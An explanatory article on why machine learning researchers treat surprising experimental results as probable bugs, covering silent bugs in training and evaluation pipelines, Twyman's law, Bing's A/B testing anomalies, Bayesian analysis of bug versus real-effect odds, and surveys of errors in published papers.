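# Distrusting surprising experimental results as a defense against silent bugs in machine learning

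## What does it mean to distrust a surprising result?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Much of what researchers know about these programs comes from experiments in which they train a model and measure how well it performs. Sometimes the result is much better or much worse than they expected. Senior researchers often tell newcomers to treat such a result as a probable mistake of their own, and to look for the mistake before they explain the result, build on it or tell anyone about it. Other fields have similar sayings, such as Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong.

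Following one experiment from start to finish shows how many places it can go wrong, which makes the advice to distrust surprising results sound less like mere modesty.

### From data to score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether practice on worked solutions improves the school arithmetic of a small language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The researcher collects 10,000 word problems with solutions as training data, the examples the model learns from. To measure progress, the researcher uses a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that different groups use to compare models. Its 1,000 problems are the test data, and they have to stay out of training because a model that has already seen the answers may remember them instead of solving the problems. The researcher also needs a baseline, the existing method or untreated model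 that the new result is compared with. Here the baseline is the same model before practice, which scores 40%. The researcher expects practice to add three or four percentage points.

The researcher first cleans the data, but a line of code meant to drop garbled problems also drops every problem with a fraction in it. The model then trains on an easier set of problems than the researcher thinks, and nothing on the screen shows the mistake.

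Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The input to a model built for conversation should also have markers around each message, in a particular layout called the chat template. If the layout is slightly wrong, the model still answers, often only somewhat worse than it should, so the mistake is easy to miss.

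The model is then trained. It gets a stretch of tokens and predicts the next one, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the prediction less wrong. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, mentions a mistake that can happen at this step. The positions are off by one, so the input includes the token that the model is supposed to predict. The model can then do very well in training by copying that token, without learning any arithmetic.

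After training, the model writes solutions to the test problems. If the researcher sets the length limit too low, long solutions stop before they reach the answer. Some models can reason in writing before they reply, and at least one research team has accidentally run such a model with its reasoning switched off.

The model writes a paragraph of text, so another piece of code has to find the final answer in it, a step called answer extraction. A simple method takes the last number in the paragraph. Suppose that before practice the model solves 600 of the 1,000 problems, but in 200 of those it adds a friendly remark after the answer, such as "that leaves 12 apples, enough for 3 pies." The code takes 3 as the answer and marks the solution wrong, which is why the baseline scored only 40%. After practice the model still solves 600 problems, but it has learned to end on the answer, as the worked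 solutions did. Its score rises 20 points to 60%, even though it is no better at arithmetic than before.

Even the final accuracy calculation can be wrong. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 problems correctly and hits its length limit on 200 others, scoring code that leaves those 200 out of the total will report an accuracy of 75% instead of 60%.

Every one of these mistakes ends in a percentage, and all of the percentages would look perfectly respectable in a table.

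### Crashes and silent bugs

A silent bug is an error in code, data or configuration that changes a result without causing a crash or a warning. It can therefore put a false number into a paper. A crash may take an afternoon to fix, but it stops the program before it produces a result, and the programmer gets an error message that points to a line in the code.

Karpathy argues that training a neural network is unusually prone to silent bugs. In ordinary software, passing text where a program expects an integer often triggers an error, but training code can be put together wrongly even when every line is valid. Karpathy writes that a misconfigured network "will throw exceptions only if you're lucky"; mostly it trains anyway and works a bit worse. This is partly because a network can learn to compensate for a fault in its inputs, so the fault doesn't show in its score.

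An older example shows how small the error can be. In his talk *Sanity Checks*, David Duvenaud (2013) described a bug in a published paper that compared models of how prawns move in groups. The data came from 102 repetitions of the experiment. The code included a short loop meant to remove some of the video frames within each repetition, since neighbouring frames carry nearly the same information. Instead, each pass of the loop removed every second repetition. After seven passes only one repetition was left, and the other 95 passes changed nothing. The program then compared the models on that one repetition and returned its numbers as usual. According to a later note on Duvenaud's slides, the paper was corrected and republished.

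### Bugs, design flaws and noise

The twenty-point gain in arithmetic is an artifact, an apparent effect that the experiment's own setup produces. Artifacts can come from bugs, design flaws or noise. People often treat these as the same thing. For instance, Ehud Reiter (2025), in *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, uses "bugs", in quotation marks, to cover bad data and models that "cheat" as well as faulty code. Distinguishing them matters because a check that exposes one can be useless against another.

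A bug makes the experiment do something other than what the researcher intended. Reading the code or looking at the outputs can reveal it, but rerunning the experiment usually cannot, because the faulty code makes the same mistake every time. The answer-extraction error above would produce the same twenty-point difference on every run, even on a colleague's computer.

An experiment has a design flaw when the code does what the researcher intended but the comparison doesn't answer the question. Suppose the researcher compares the practised model with a baseline that receives each problem with no instructions. The baseline might have gained as much from one added sentence asking it to show its working. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of practice from the effect of such an instruction, and reading the code won't reveal this flaw because the code is correct.

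Noise is chance variation. Training and testing involve many random choices, such as the model's starting weights, the order in which it sees the examples and the words it picks when it writes. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices. Changing the seed moves the score a little, even though nothing of interest has changed. On a benchmark of 100 problems, five extra answers that are right by chance look like a gain of five points. Repeating the experiment helps here, provided that each run uses a new seed.

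Training on test data can be a bug or a flaw in the experimental design, and the inflated score would look the same either way. Duvenaud mentions a 2009 retraction by a computer vision group at Oxford that had included test cases in its training set. That would be a bug if a script copied the wrong folder. If the training text came from the web and the benchmark was also there, the code would be correct but the design would be flawed.

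### The advice in its authors' words

The bluntest version of this advice, which circulates among AI safety researchers, is to assume an 80% chance that a shocking result from your own experiment is a bug until you have shown that it isn't. The researcher should search thoroughly for bugs before fitting a theory to the data, and even then a bug may remain. The 80% figure is a rule of thumb from experience, not a count of past cases. The restriction to one's own experiments matters because researchers can open their own code, print the data and remember which parts were written in a hurry. Readers of someone else's paper often can't do any of this.

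Reiter, a computer scientist who works on language technology, wrote in December 2025 about a student whose simple model got 100% accuracy on a difficult task. Reiter told the student that the likely cause was data contamination, meaning that the model had somehow been exposed to the test answers. Reiter based this diagnosis on the score alone and does not report whether anyone confirmed it, but it was probably right, because a simple model has no obvious way to be perfect at something hard. Reiter also complains that many datasets in the field contain flawed data, which is another reason to suspect a perfect score. If some of the official answers are wrong, a model can reach 100% only by giving those wrong answers too, and it is hard to see how it would do that by actually solving the problems.

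A result can be surprising even when the scores are unremarkable. Reiter also describes a case in which two systems had identical performance. Different systems seldom tie exactly, so Reiter's team investigated and found a software bug in the step that prepared the systems' outputs for evaluation.

Duvenaud advises researchers to notice when they are confused and when they are rationalizing. One red flag is looking at a single number and making up a story about why it rose or fell. For example, someone who has incorrectly implemented the attention mechanism (the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones) may run several experiments, see that removing it makes no difference, and conclude that attention does not do much. That explanation fits the data very well, even though the bug caused the result. Duvenaud's first takeaway is "You probably have bugs", and the slides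 give the speaker's own rate as about one per line of Matlab.

Karpathy is more concerned with how a researcher comes to be surprised. Surprise requires an expectation, and someone who just runs the code and looks at the score may accept almost any number. Karpathy therefore builds a model up from simple to complex and makes "concrete hypotheses about what will happen" at each step. If a prediction fails, Karpathy investigates until some issue turns up. The researcher in the arithmetic example had expected three or four points, so twenty looked odd.

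Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, applies scepticism to more than bugs. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) warns that by default "many research insights will be false" and that knowing this is not enough. Too little scepticism feels just like doing research, Nanda points out, and resolving to be more sceptical doesn't achieve much. Nanda instead recommends active work, such as listing other explanations for an observation and asking which of them would have made it more likely. One of Nanda's most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that its authors never tested a simple, boring explanation. Such explanations include design flaws, which a search for bugs would miss.

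### Looking for bugs first

Distrusting a surprising result means checking it for bugs before drawing conclusions from it, not assuming it is false. Even if the 80% figure is right, one shocking result in five is something other than a bug, and a result that survives a serious search for errors deserves more trust than it had before.

Looking for bugs first is worthwhile even when a surprising result is very probably real. Suppose that basic checks take two hours and catch half of all bugs, and that the chance of a bug is only 10%. Suppose also that the researcher would otherwise spend two weeks, or 80 working hours, building on the result, and that a bug would make all of that work worthless. Checking first then takes two hours and saves 0.10 × 0.5 × 80 = 4 hours on average. Reiter similarly argues that spending an hour or two looking at data, outputs and scores will find many problems,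 though not all, and can save a researcher from spending weeks or months on a broken experiment.

Looking for errors can also rescue a true finding. Duvenaud tells of a lab member who almost left good results out of a paper for NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, because a sign error in the plots made them look disappointing. The advice therefore has to apply to bad surprises as much as to good ones, which is hard when a bad result confirms a researcher's private doubts.

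How strictly to keep to the order is less settled. The 80% version allows no theorizing until the search for bugs is over. Nanda is more relaxed about the early, exploratory part of a project, where believing something false for a while does little harm as long as the researcher moves fast and keeps trying to disprove it. Nanda also considers it a mistake to be so sceptical that one never explores what a promising idea would imply, because those implications suggest the next good experiment. The strict order seems right for a result that weeks of further work will depend on, but excessive for a hunch that another ten-minute experiment could disprove. Checking can also take too long. Alignment researchers who urge their juniors to do sanity checks stress that these should be quick. A five-minute look at the data has gone too far if it turns into three hours of building software to classify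 every output.

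## Where does Twyman's law come from?

Tony Twyman spent more than fifty years in British audience research, estimating how many people watch television and listen to the radio. He read mathematics at Cambridge and later taught experimental psychology at Birkbeck College in London, according to Daily Research News Online's *Obituary* (2014). Early in his career he was a director of Attwood Statistics, which set up the first measurement service for commercial television. From 1967 until he retired in 2010, he gave technical advice to the bodies that oversaw the industry's viewing figures. He died in 2014, aged 82. The obituary does not mention the law.

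Measuring television audiences could easily lead someone to Twyman's law. Researchers can't count everyone who watches a programme, so they record viewing in a sample of homes and scale it up. Suppose 3,000 homes represent 18 million, so each counts for 6,000. If ten of them watch a late-night programme, its estimated audience is 60,000 homes. Faulty meters in ten other homes could double that estimate overnight by logging the wrong channel. An analyst who has seen this happen a few times will check the meters before trusting a sudden increase.

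### The law in print

*Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020), a chapter in a handbook on web experiments by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, credits the law to Twyman but says he apparently never put it in writing. Other people wrote it down in several versions.

Writers often trace the first printed version of Twyman's law to *Data Reduction*, a 1975 book by the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg. In *Episode 36* of their podcast *Nullius in Verba*, Mehta and Lakens instead cite Ehrenberg's *The Teaching of Statistics*, published the same year in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, as the earliest scholarly reference. They do not quote the passage, and Ehrenberg may well have used the saying in both places. The author and year look fairly safe because the two attributions agree on them, but the usual credit to *Data Reduction* is less certain.

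In the best-known wording of Twyman's law, surprising figures are "usually wrong". Mehta and Lakens word it differently: "the more unusual or interesting the data", the more likely it is that some kind of error produced them. People quote the two interchangeably, but the second doesn't imply that most surprising figures are wrong, only that the chance of error rises with how surprising they are.

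"Usually wrong" means that more than half of all interesting figures are errors. The "more unusual" wording means only that the risk of error rises as figures get stranger. Suppose an analyst checks every figure and finds that 1% of the ordinary ones, 10% of the strange ones and 30% of the strangest are wrong. The "more unusual" wording would then be true, but "usually wrong" would be false, because even the strangest figures are right 70% of the time.

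"Usually wrong" is therefore the stronger claim about any one interesting figure, and the easier one to refute by counting. The 80% rule of thumb is a claim of this kind. Neither wording strictly implies the other. If errors caused 60% of interesting figures at every level of strangeness, "usually wrong" would hold even though the risk of error didn't rise with strangeness.

The wordings also differ on whether the figure itself is wrong or is the result of an error. An error can produce an accurate figure, as can happen with a search engine.

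### Experiments on web users

Ron Kohavi joined Microsoft in 2005 and founded its Experimentation Platform team a year later, according to HackerNoon's *Why we are still in the Alchemy days of influencing online behavior*. The team worked on A/B tests, which are controlled experiments on live websites. In the simplest kind, the site randomly assigns each user to a control group (A), which sees the existing page, or a treatment group (B), which sees a changed one. Each user sees the same version on later visits. The site logs what people do, and analysts compare the groups on measures such as revenue per user. Because assignment is random, a holiday or a big news story should affect both groups about equally. If the difference between the groups is too large to be luck, the change to the page probably caused it.

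Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that large gains are rare at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where most experiments fail and the successful ones improve key measures by 0.1% to 1%. When a result was exceptionally strong, they write, "we learned to call out Twyman's law". They support this habit with a probability calculation and admit that people are more inclined to celebrate good news than to investigate it.

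In practice, invoking Twyman's law meant doing more work before relying on a result. In 2013 Bing tested slightly different font colours, and the results suggested they were worth over $10 million a year. That was a surprisingly large gain for such a small change, so the group ran the test again on 32 million users, and the gain held.

Kohavi (2022) recommends combining the evidence from such repeat runs. Suppose two independent runs each give a result so large that luck alone would match it only one time in 20. Under Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such results that the group used in 2014, luck alone would produce combined evidence that strong about one time in 57. A second run is good protection against noise, but not against most bugs.

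Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, recalls invoking the law many times at Microsoft and later at Airbnb, and says that "probably 9 out of 10 times" someone found a problem that invalidated the result. That supports the "usually wrong" wording, at least for extreme results at big web companies. But the figure is an estimate from memory and covers only results Kohavi already found suspicious.

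### The bug that raised revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper about five puzzling results, describes an experiment in which a bug made Bing show users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Bing judged its long-term progress by its share of all search queries and by its revenue, so the bug appeared to be a large improvement.

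The counts were correct. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, which raised the number of queries. The ads looked more relevant next to such poor results, so people clicked on them more, which raised revenue. The mistake was to interpret these increases as signs of a better search engine, which would have been a reason to make Bing worse on purpose. Kohavi and colleagues compare the effect to a shop that raises its prices and earns more for a while, until its customers go elsewhere.

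To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users have five sessions each and make two queries per session, or 10,000 queries in total. If bad results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 11,000, a 10% gain that comes entirely from people having to search more to find what they want.

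The number of users can't measure success in an A/B test, because the design fixes how many people are in each group. Queries per session should fall when the search engine improves, provided people are finding what they need and not giving up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise because satisfied people come back. Bing made it a key part of the measure it uses to judge experiments.

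This case suggests that Twyman's law applies to more than arithmetic errors. Anyone auditing the logs would have found the figures accurate, and would have learned more by looking at the search results themselves.

In another of the five puzzles, the figure itself was wrong. Engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. It made the site slightly slower, yet users seemed to click more. Each click is recorded by sending a short message to the site's server, but browsers such as Safari often cancelled that message when the user moved on to the next page. The delay gave more of the messages time to arrive. If users click 1,000 times and 200 messages get lost, the log shows 800 clicks. If only 100 get lost, it shows 900, a gain of 12.5% even though the number of clicks is the same.

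The problem was easy to spot once the team understood its cause. Internet Explorer did not cancel the messages, so a rise in clicks only from other browsers was probably a logging fault.

### Comparing two identical groups

An A/A test splits a site's users at random into two groups, as an A/B test does, but shows both groups exactly the same thing. Any difference between the groups must come from luck or from a fault in the system.

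Analysts commonly call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. By that standard, about one A/A test in 20 should find a "significant" difference even when everything works, so a single significant A/A test proves very little. But because the researcher knows in advance what the results should look like, A/A tests are a good and easy sanity check. In 200 A/A tests, about ten should come out significant. Sixty would mean that the system regularly finds effects that aren't there. Zero would be suspicious too, since it would suggest that the system overestimates the noise and will miss real effects.

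In the 2012 paper, Kohavi and colleagues call the A/A test their most useful tool for finding problems in working systems and recommend running such tests all the time. A/A tests can reveal the problem behind another of the five puzzles, in which an experiment produced surprising results, including changes in measures unrelated to the feature being tested. When the team repeated the experiment with more users, many of the effects disappeared.

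The explanation was that Bing reused the same groups of users from one experiment to the next. Users affected by an earlier experiment were still behaving differently when the next one began. Three months after one particularly bad bug, the groups had not fully recovered. An A/A test can show that the groups differ before the new experiment has changed anything. The remedy was to reshuffle the users for each experiment.

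A/A tests also show how convincing noise can look. The 2012 paper graphs the first four days of an A/A test, in which the measured effect starts out negative and climbs steadily towards zero. Someone who saw this graph after building a new feature would probably conclude that users were getting used to it and would soon like it. Early averages swing widely because they rest on few users. When the true effect is zero, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will hold 95% of results by the end of a three-week experiment.

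### Counting the groups

An A/A test checks the experiment system, not the change being tested, so it would have missed the bug that ruined Bing's search results. In another routine check, analysts count the users in each group of the real experiment and compare the counts with the planned split. If the site was supposed to split users evenly and the groups differ in size by more than chance can explain, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch. Kohavi and colleagues consider this a good indication of a bug.

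Even a few missing users can distort a comparison of averages. Suppose a new shopping page crashes on old phones before the site can log the visit. People with old phones are then missing from the treatment group but not from the control group. If they tend to spend less than other customers, average spending in the treatment group goes up, even though the new page hasn't increased sales. The uneven group sizes may be the only visible sign of the crash.

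Whether a split is too uneven depends on the number of users. If an experiment is intended to split 10,000 users evenly, chance produces a gap at least as large as 4,900 to 5,100 about one time in 22. With a million users, a split of 490,000 to 510,000 has the same proportions but would practically never happen by chance.

A result can pass this check and still deserve suspicion. In 2023 Kohavi reviewed a published test in which a software company changed the text on a button from "Get started" to "Watch a demo" and reported 75% more clicks per visitor. The groups had 22,208 and 22,129 visitors, a difference well within chance. Kohavi still distrusted the result and recommended repeating the test at least once. A 75% increase seemed far too large for a change of wording. The company's page also still showed the old button, which would be odd if the new one worked so well.

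### The ad headline that made too much money

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2020 handbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, opens with an experiment at Bing. In 2012 an employee suggested giving ads longer headlines by joining the title to the first line of text below it. The idea got a low priority and waited for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. A few hours into the A/B test, an automatic alert went off because the new headlines were bringing in unusually high revenue. An alert like that usually means a serious bug, such as logging all revenue twice or showing a page with nothing but ads.

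This time the checks found no fault. The longer headlines had raised revenue by 12%, which at the time was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Higher revenue didn't prove that the change was good, since the bug that spoiled Bing's search results had raised revenue by much more. But the longer headlines did no significant harm to the main measures of user experience, and the gain held up when Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period. It was the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple change improves results by that much only once every few years.

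## Why does surprise make an error more likely?

Bing's longer ad headlines were a real improvement, but it was still reasonable to suspect a bug when the alert went off. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, explains why a surprising number makes an error more likely. It also shows how much the probability of an error depends on what a researcher assumes about bugs and real effects.

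### Comparing a bug with a real effect

Suppose a result has only two possible explanations, a real effect or a bug. Each explanation has a prior, its probability before anyone sees the result, and a posterior, its probability afterwards.

There are two ways to write the probability that an experiment has a bug and also gives this result:

P(bug) × P(result | bug) = P(result) × P(bug | result)

The vertical bar means "given". The same equation holds with "real" in place of "bug". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(result), which is hard to estimate, and leaves Bayes' rule in its odds form:

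P(bug | result) / P(real | result) = [P(bug) / P(real)] × [P(result | bug) / P(result | real)]

The odds of a bug after seeing a result equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if there is a bug than if the effect is real.

Suppose one in ten experiments on school arithmetic has a bug, so the prior odds of a bug are 1 to 9. Suppose also that one bug in 50 produces a gain of about twenty points, like the one reported, while only one sound experiment in 10,000 does. The likelihood ratio is then 200, so the odds of a bug rise to 200 to 9, a probability of about 96%. A bug is the more likely explanation even though few bugs would produce this gain, because a real effect would produce it even less often.

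### When real successes are rare

In their 2014 paper, Kohavi and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how often a statistically significant result is real, leaving bugs aside at first. Their formula uses three numbers. The significance level, α, is the chance of a significant result from luck alone, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, usually 80%. The prior, π, is the probability that the change being tested works.

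P(real | significant) = (power × π) / [power × π + α × (1 − π)]

On average, about a third of experiments at Microsoft succeeded. At that rate, 500 out of 1,500 experiments would test a change that works, and 400 of those would give a significant result. Of the other 1,000, 50 would give a significant result by chance. So 400 of the 450 significant results, or 89%, would be real.

Breakthroughs are much rarer, perhaps one in 500 Bing experiments. Out of 50,000 experiments, 100 would be breakthroughs. Of those, 80 would produce significant results, but so would 2,495 of the other experiments. A significant result therefore has only a 3.1% chance of being a real breakthrough, even though the statistical test is the same.

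*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) corrects α in the formula from the usual 5% to 2.5%, because the 5% covers changes in both directions and only improvements count as successes. This raises the two answers to 94% and 6%.

Kohavi and colleagues also discuss a published A/B test that reported a 337% increase in the conversion rate, the share of visitors who did what the site's owners wanted, such as buying something. The old page converted 3 of 82 visitors and the new one 12 of 75. The result was statistically significant, but the test was so small that its power was only about 3%. Even if a third of such ideas work, the formula gives a 63% chance that the result was a false positive. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would require a result that luck alone would match no more than 0.16% of the time. In tens of thousands of tests at several companies, they had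 never seen a change improve the conversion rate by anything near 337%.

### Why running it again may not help

A rerun protects well against luck. With the 2014 figures, each significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. A supposed breakthrough that starts with a one in 500 chance of being real reaches 3.1% after one significant result, 34% after two and 89% after three. Most lucky results fail to reach significance three times. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

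A bug can produce the same misleading result in every rerun. Kohavi and colleagues describe one at MSN, Microsoft's web portal, where engineers tested a new way of suggesting searches as people typed. The number of searches going from MSN to Bing rose dramatically, but only because the new code sent two searches whenever a user picked a suggestion. If a bug always gives a significant gain and a real effect does so 80% of the time, a rerun that shows the gain again makes a bug slightly more likely than before.

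*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) adds to the formula a term, u, that can represent bugs. It is the share of analyses that should have found nothing but end up as findings because of bias. Ioannidis defines bias as any fault in the design, data, analysis or presentation that tends to produce false findings. This includes faulty code and selective reporting, but not chance.

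An experiment now gives a positive result with probability α + u(1 − α) if there is no real effect, and power + u(1 − power) if there is one. If u is 10%, these probabilities are 14.5% and 82%, so a positive result multiplies the odds of a real effect by only 5.7 instead of 16. The probability that the effect is real, given a positive result, falls from 89% to 74% for the more likely hypothesis and from 3.1% to 1.1% for the less likely one.

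More data can't make up for this. In a reply to critics under the same main title, Ioannidis (2007) points out that even if chance errors disappeared completely, the probability that a finding is true could not exceed

1 − u / (R + u)

where R is the prior odds that the effect is real. For a one-in-500 breakthrough with u at 10%, the ceiling is 2%. Testing a language model on a million questions instead of a thousand would nearly eliminate luck, but the probability would stay below 2% until someone reduced the risk of a bug.

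Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that the model is partly circular, because it weakens the evidence so much that even large collections of studies can never show anything very convincing, which makes a pessimistic conclusion hard to avoid. Ioannidis answered that the model's estimates range from 0.1% to 85% depending on the type of study, and that most would probably stay below 50% outside large randomized trials even with no bias. The objection still matters for bugs, because the ceiling depends on u, which is often a guess.

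The term is also the same for a two-point finding and a sixty-point finding, so it can't explain why the larger one deserves more suspicion. The calculation has to include the size of the result to explain that.

### Why large gains are suspicious

To explain Twyman's law, Kohavi and colleagues assume that changes in sessions per user, Bing's measure of how often people come back, follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%. Under that assumption, about two thirds of experiments change the figure by less than 0.25%. A gain of 2.0% would be eight standard deviations from zero. The probability of a change that large is about one in a million billion, so the team would start looking for a bug even if the result were statistically significant.

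Distrusting a surprising experimental result is similar to how journal editors treat a proof that P = NP, a claim in computer science that most experts believe is false. The editor sends the proof to a reviewer to find the mistake, along with a form letter that has a blank for the page number where the mistake appears.

A very improbable result suggests a bug only if bugs can produce such a result, though they don't have to do so often. If only one experiment in 10,000 had a bug that moved sessions per user by 2% or more, a movement that large would still be roughly 100 billion times more likely to come from a bug than from a real effect.

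A less extreme example shows how suspicion grows with the size of a gain. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 experiments, 90,000 with sound code and 10,000 with a bug. In both groups, the gains are normally distributed around zero, but the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the sound experiments and 10 points for the buggy ones. The table shows how many experiments have a result within 0.05 points of each gain.

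| Observed gain | Sound experiments | Experiments with a bug | Chance of a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3,169 | 40 | 1% |
| 2 points | 486 | 39 | 7% |
| 3 points | 40 | 38 | 49% |
| 4 points | 1.2 | 37 | 97% |

The number of experiments with a bug hardly changes from row to row, because a bug is about as likely to give a gain of 4 points as a gain of 0.5. The chance of a bug rises with the size of the gain because sound experiments almost never give large gains. It goes from 50% at a gain of 3 points to near certainty at 4. The curves are symmetrical, so an unexpected loss of 4 points is just as suspicious.

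The rule works because bugs produce extreme results more often than real effects do. If both had the same spread, the chance of a bug would be 10% for a gain of any size, surprising or not. If bugs usually had smaller effects than real improvements, a large gain would make a bug less likely.

Bugs in machine learning probably produce extreme results more often than real improvements do. A real improvement has to come from the model doing the task better, which is hard, especially if other researchers have already found the easy gains. But a bug that leaks the test answers into the training data can raise a score from 40% to nearly 100% without improving the model's ability at all.

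Errors in other sciences also have wide tails. *Not Normal*, a study of published scientific measurements, found that up to 10% of results disagree by more than five times their stated uncertainty. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one in a million would. Even the best scientists measuring well-understood quantities seem to have trouble getting the rate below about one in 1,000. The study doesn't cover machine learning, but it suggests that researchers underestimate how wrong a careful measurement can be.

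### Mrs Stewart and the cards

The physicist E. T. Jaynes describes an extreme case of how strong evidence for a claim can make an error more believable instead of proving the claim. The case is in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, part of chapter 5 of his textbook *Probability Theory*.

In an experiment reported in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy. Each guess had a one-in-five chance of being right by luck. Over 37,100 guesses, luck should have given about 7,420 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 77. The report gave 9,410, almost 26 standard deviations more. Her success rate was only 25% instead of 20%, but luck could not plausibly explain that difference over so many guesses. The data were about 10¹³⁶ times more probable if she had a telepathic success rate of 25% than if she was guessing at random.

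Jaynes gave telepathy a prior of about one in ten billion. A factor of 10¹³⁶ would easily overcome that if luck and telepathy were the only possibilities, but someone might also have recorded the guesses wrongly, left out her bad days, missed a hidden mirror or invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the innocent mistakes.

Suppose the prior probability of such an error is one in 1,000. Before the experiment, luck is by far the most likely explanation. The result practically eliminates luck, but an error could produce the same figures about as easily as telepathy could, so an error remains ten million times more likely than telepathy. The probability of an error therefore rises from 0.1% to 99.99999%.

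Another 37,000 guesses at the same success rate would not have convinced Jaynes of telepathy, because the existing guesses had already ruled out luck. To convince him, an experimenter had to make an error less likely than telepathy, for instance with tighter controls. Jaynes also cites later evidence that supported the deception hypothesis.

The same thing can happen with far more ordinary claims. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculate how far to trust witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. They assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a few faulty line-ups, however, something draws attention to the suspect, and witnesses pick that person 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If the suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty and 1% of line-ups have this fault,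 no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has the fault, ten witnesses who agree are less convincing than three, because ten witnesses would rarely all agree at a fair line-up.

When twenty training runs share a scoring script, a single bug in that script can make all their results agree.

### When the prior is wrong

All of these calculations depend on an estimate of how large real effects tend to be, and a modest error in that estimate can reverse the conclusion. In the table, a gain of 4 points had a 97% chance of being caused by a bug. If the standard deviation of real gains were 2 points instead of 1, with everything else the same, the chance would be 13%.

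Kohavi and colleagues argue that companies that run many A/B tests can get good priors from past experiments. A researcher training language models may have only a dozen comparable experiments, some of them on outdated models. AI capabilities can also jump. A method that added one point to last year's models might add ten to a new one, and a researcher who relied on the old results would waste time looking for a bug that isn't there.

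The right comparison depends on what the researcher changed. A large gain may be ordinary if they switched to a much stronger model, but it is still suspicious if they only shuffled the training data, even in a fast-moving field.

Even a long record of past results can mislead a researcher who assumes they follow a bell curve. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,466 experiments at Bing. For one measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, the middle half of the changes fell within a range of 0.036%, but the largest gain was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the average. The paper concludes that real effects have fat tails, so very large ones occur far more often than a bell curve allows. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), an overview, adds that when tails are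 fat, an outlier is much more likely to be a real effect than a lucky draw.

This weakens the sessions-per-user argument. Azevedo and colleagues found thinner tails for two measures of long-run engagement than for the other measures, but these tails were still fatter than a bell curve's. With tails of about that shape, a change of eight standard deviations has roughly a one-in-2,900 chance of occurring, instead of one in a million billion. The one-in-10,000 bug would then be less likely than a real effect.

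However, their comparison of real effects with luck doesn't show how many outliers are bugs. They removed experiments with visible problems, such as groups of the wrong size, but bugs that left no such sign would have stayed in the data and looked exactly like fat tails.

People can also reason correctly from their priors and still reject something true. Jaynes recalls that when Pierre-Simon Laplace, a founder of probability theory, was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore. A fall of stones at Laigle in France in 1803 changed their minds, including Laplace's. Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst met similar disbelief when they developed a better way to estimate frequencies in signals. They thought people would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but the actual improvement was far larger, and at first nobody believed it. They won over the doubters by giving away the software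 so that anyone could try the method on their own data.

The 80% rule of thumb also depends on an assumption about what is normal. Suppose a result counts as shocking when it is more than 3 points from zero. Under the assumptions behind the table, 97% of shocking results would come from bugs. The figure would be 80% if only 1.4% of experiments had a bug, and 39% if one in ten did but real gains had a standard deviation of 2 points. Counting bugs in the code doesn't settle which of these is closest, because many bugs never change a result. Reiter cites a software engineering rule that even well-tested commercial code has at least one bug per 100 lines, and suspects that research code has more.

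## How often do machine learning experiments contain errors?

Several teams have looked for errors in published machine learning papers. The share of papers in which they found errors ranged from 9% to 100%, mostly because the teams searched differently and counted different things as errors.

### Repeating the experiments

The highest error rate comes from ReproHum, a project that repeats experiments in which people judge computer-written text. Reiter, who took part, writes in *Do a sanity check on your experiments* that the team tried to reproduce experiments from five papers and found problems in all five. Thomson and colleagues described these problems in 2024. The team's count covered code bugs, reporting errors (such as numbers in the paper that don't match the data) and other mistakes in carrying out the experiment.

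If only half of such papers had problems, five papers chosen at random would all have them one time in 32. So most papers of this kind probably have problems, provided these five were typical. They may not have been, because the project could only repeat certain papers. Belz, Thomson and colleagues report that only 13% of papers were easy enough to repeat and came with enough information. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made it doubtful whether repeating them would be meaningful. Experiments with human judges also involve steps that automatic benchmarks don't, such as writing instructions for the judges. And a paper with a problem can still reach the right conclusion, since a misreported number can be trivial.

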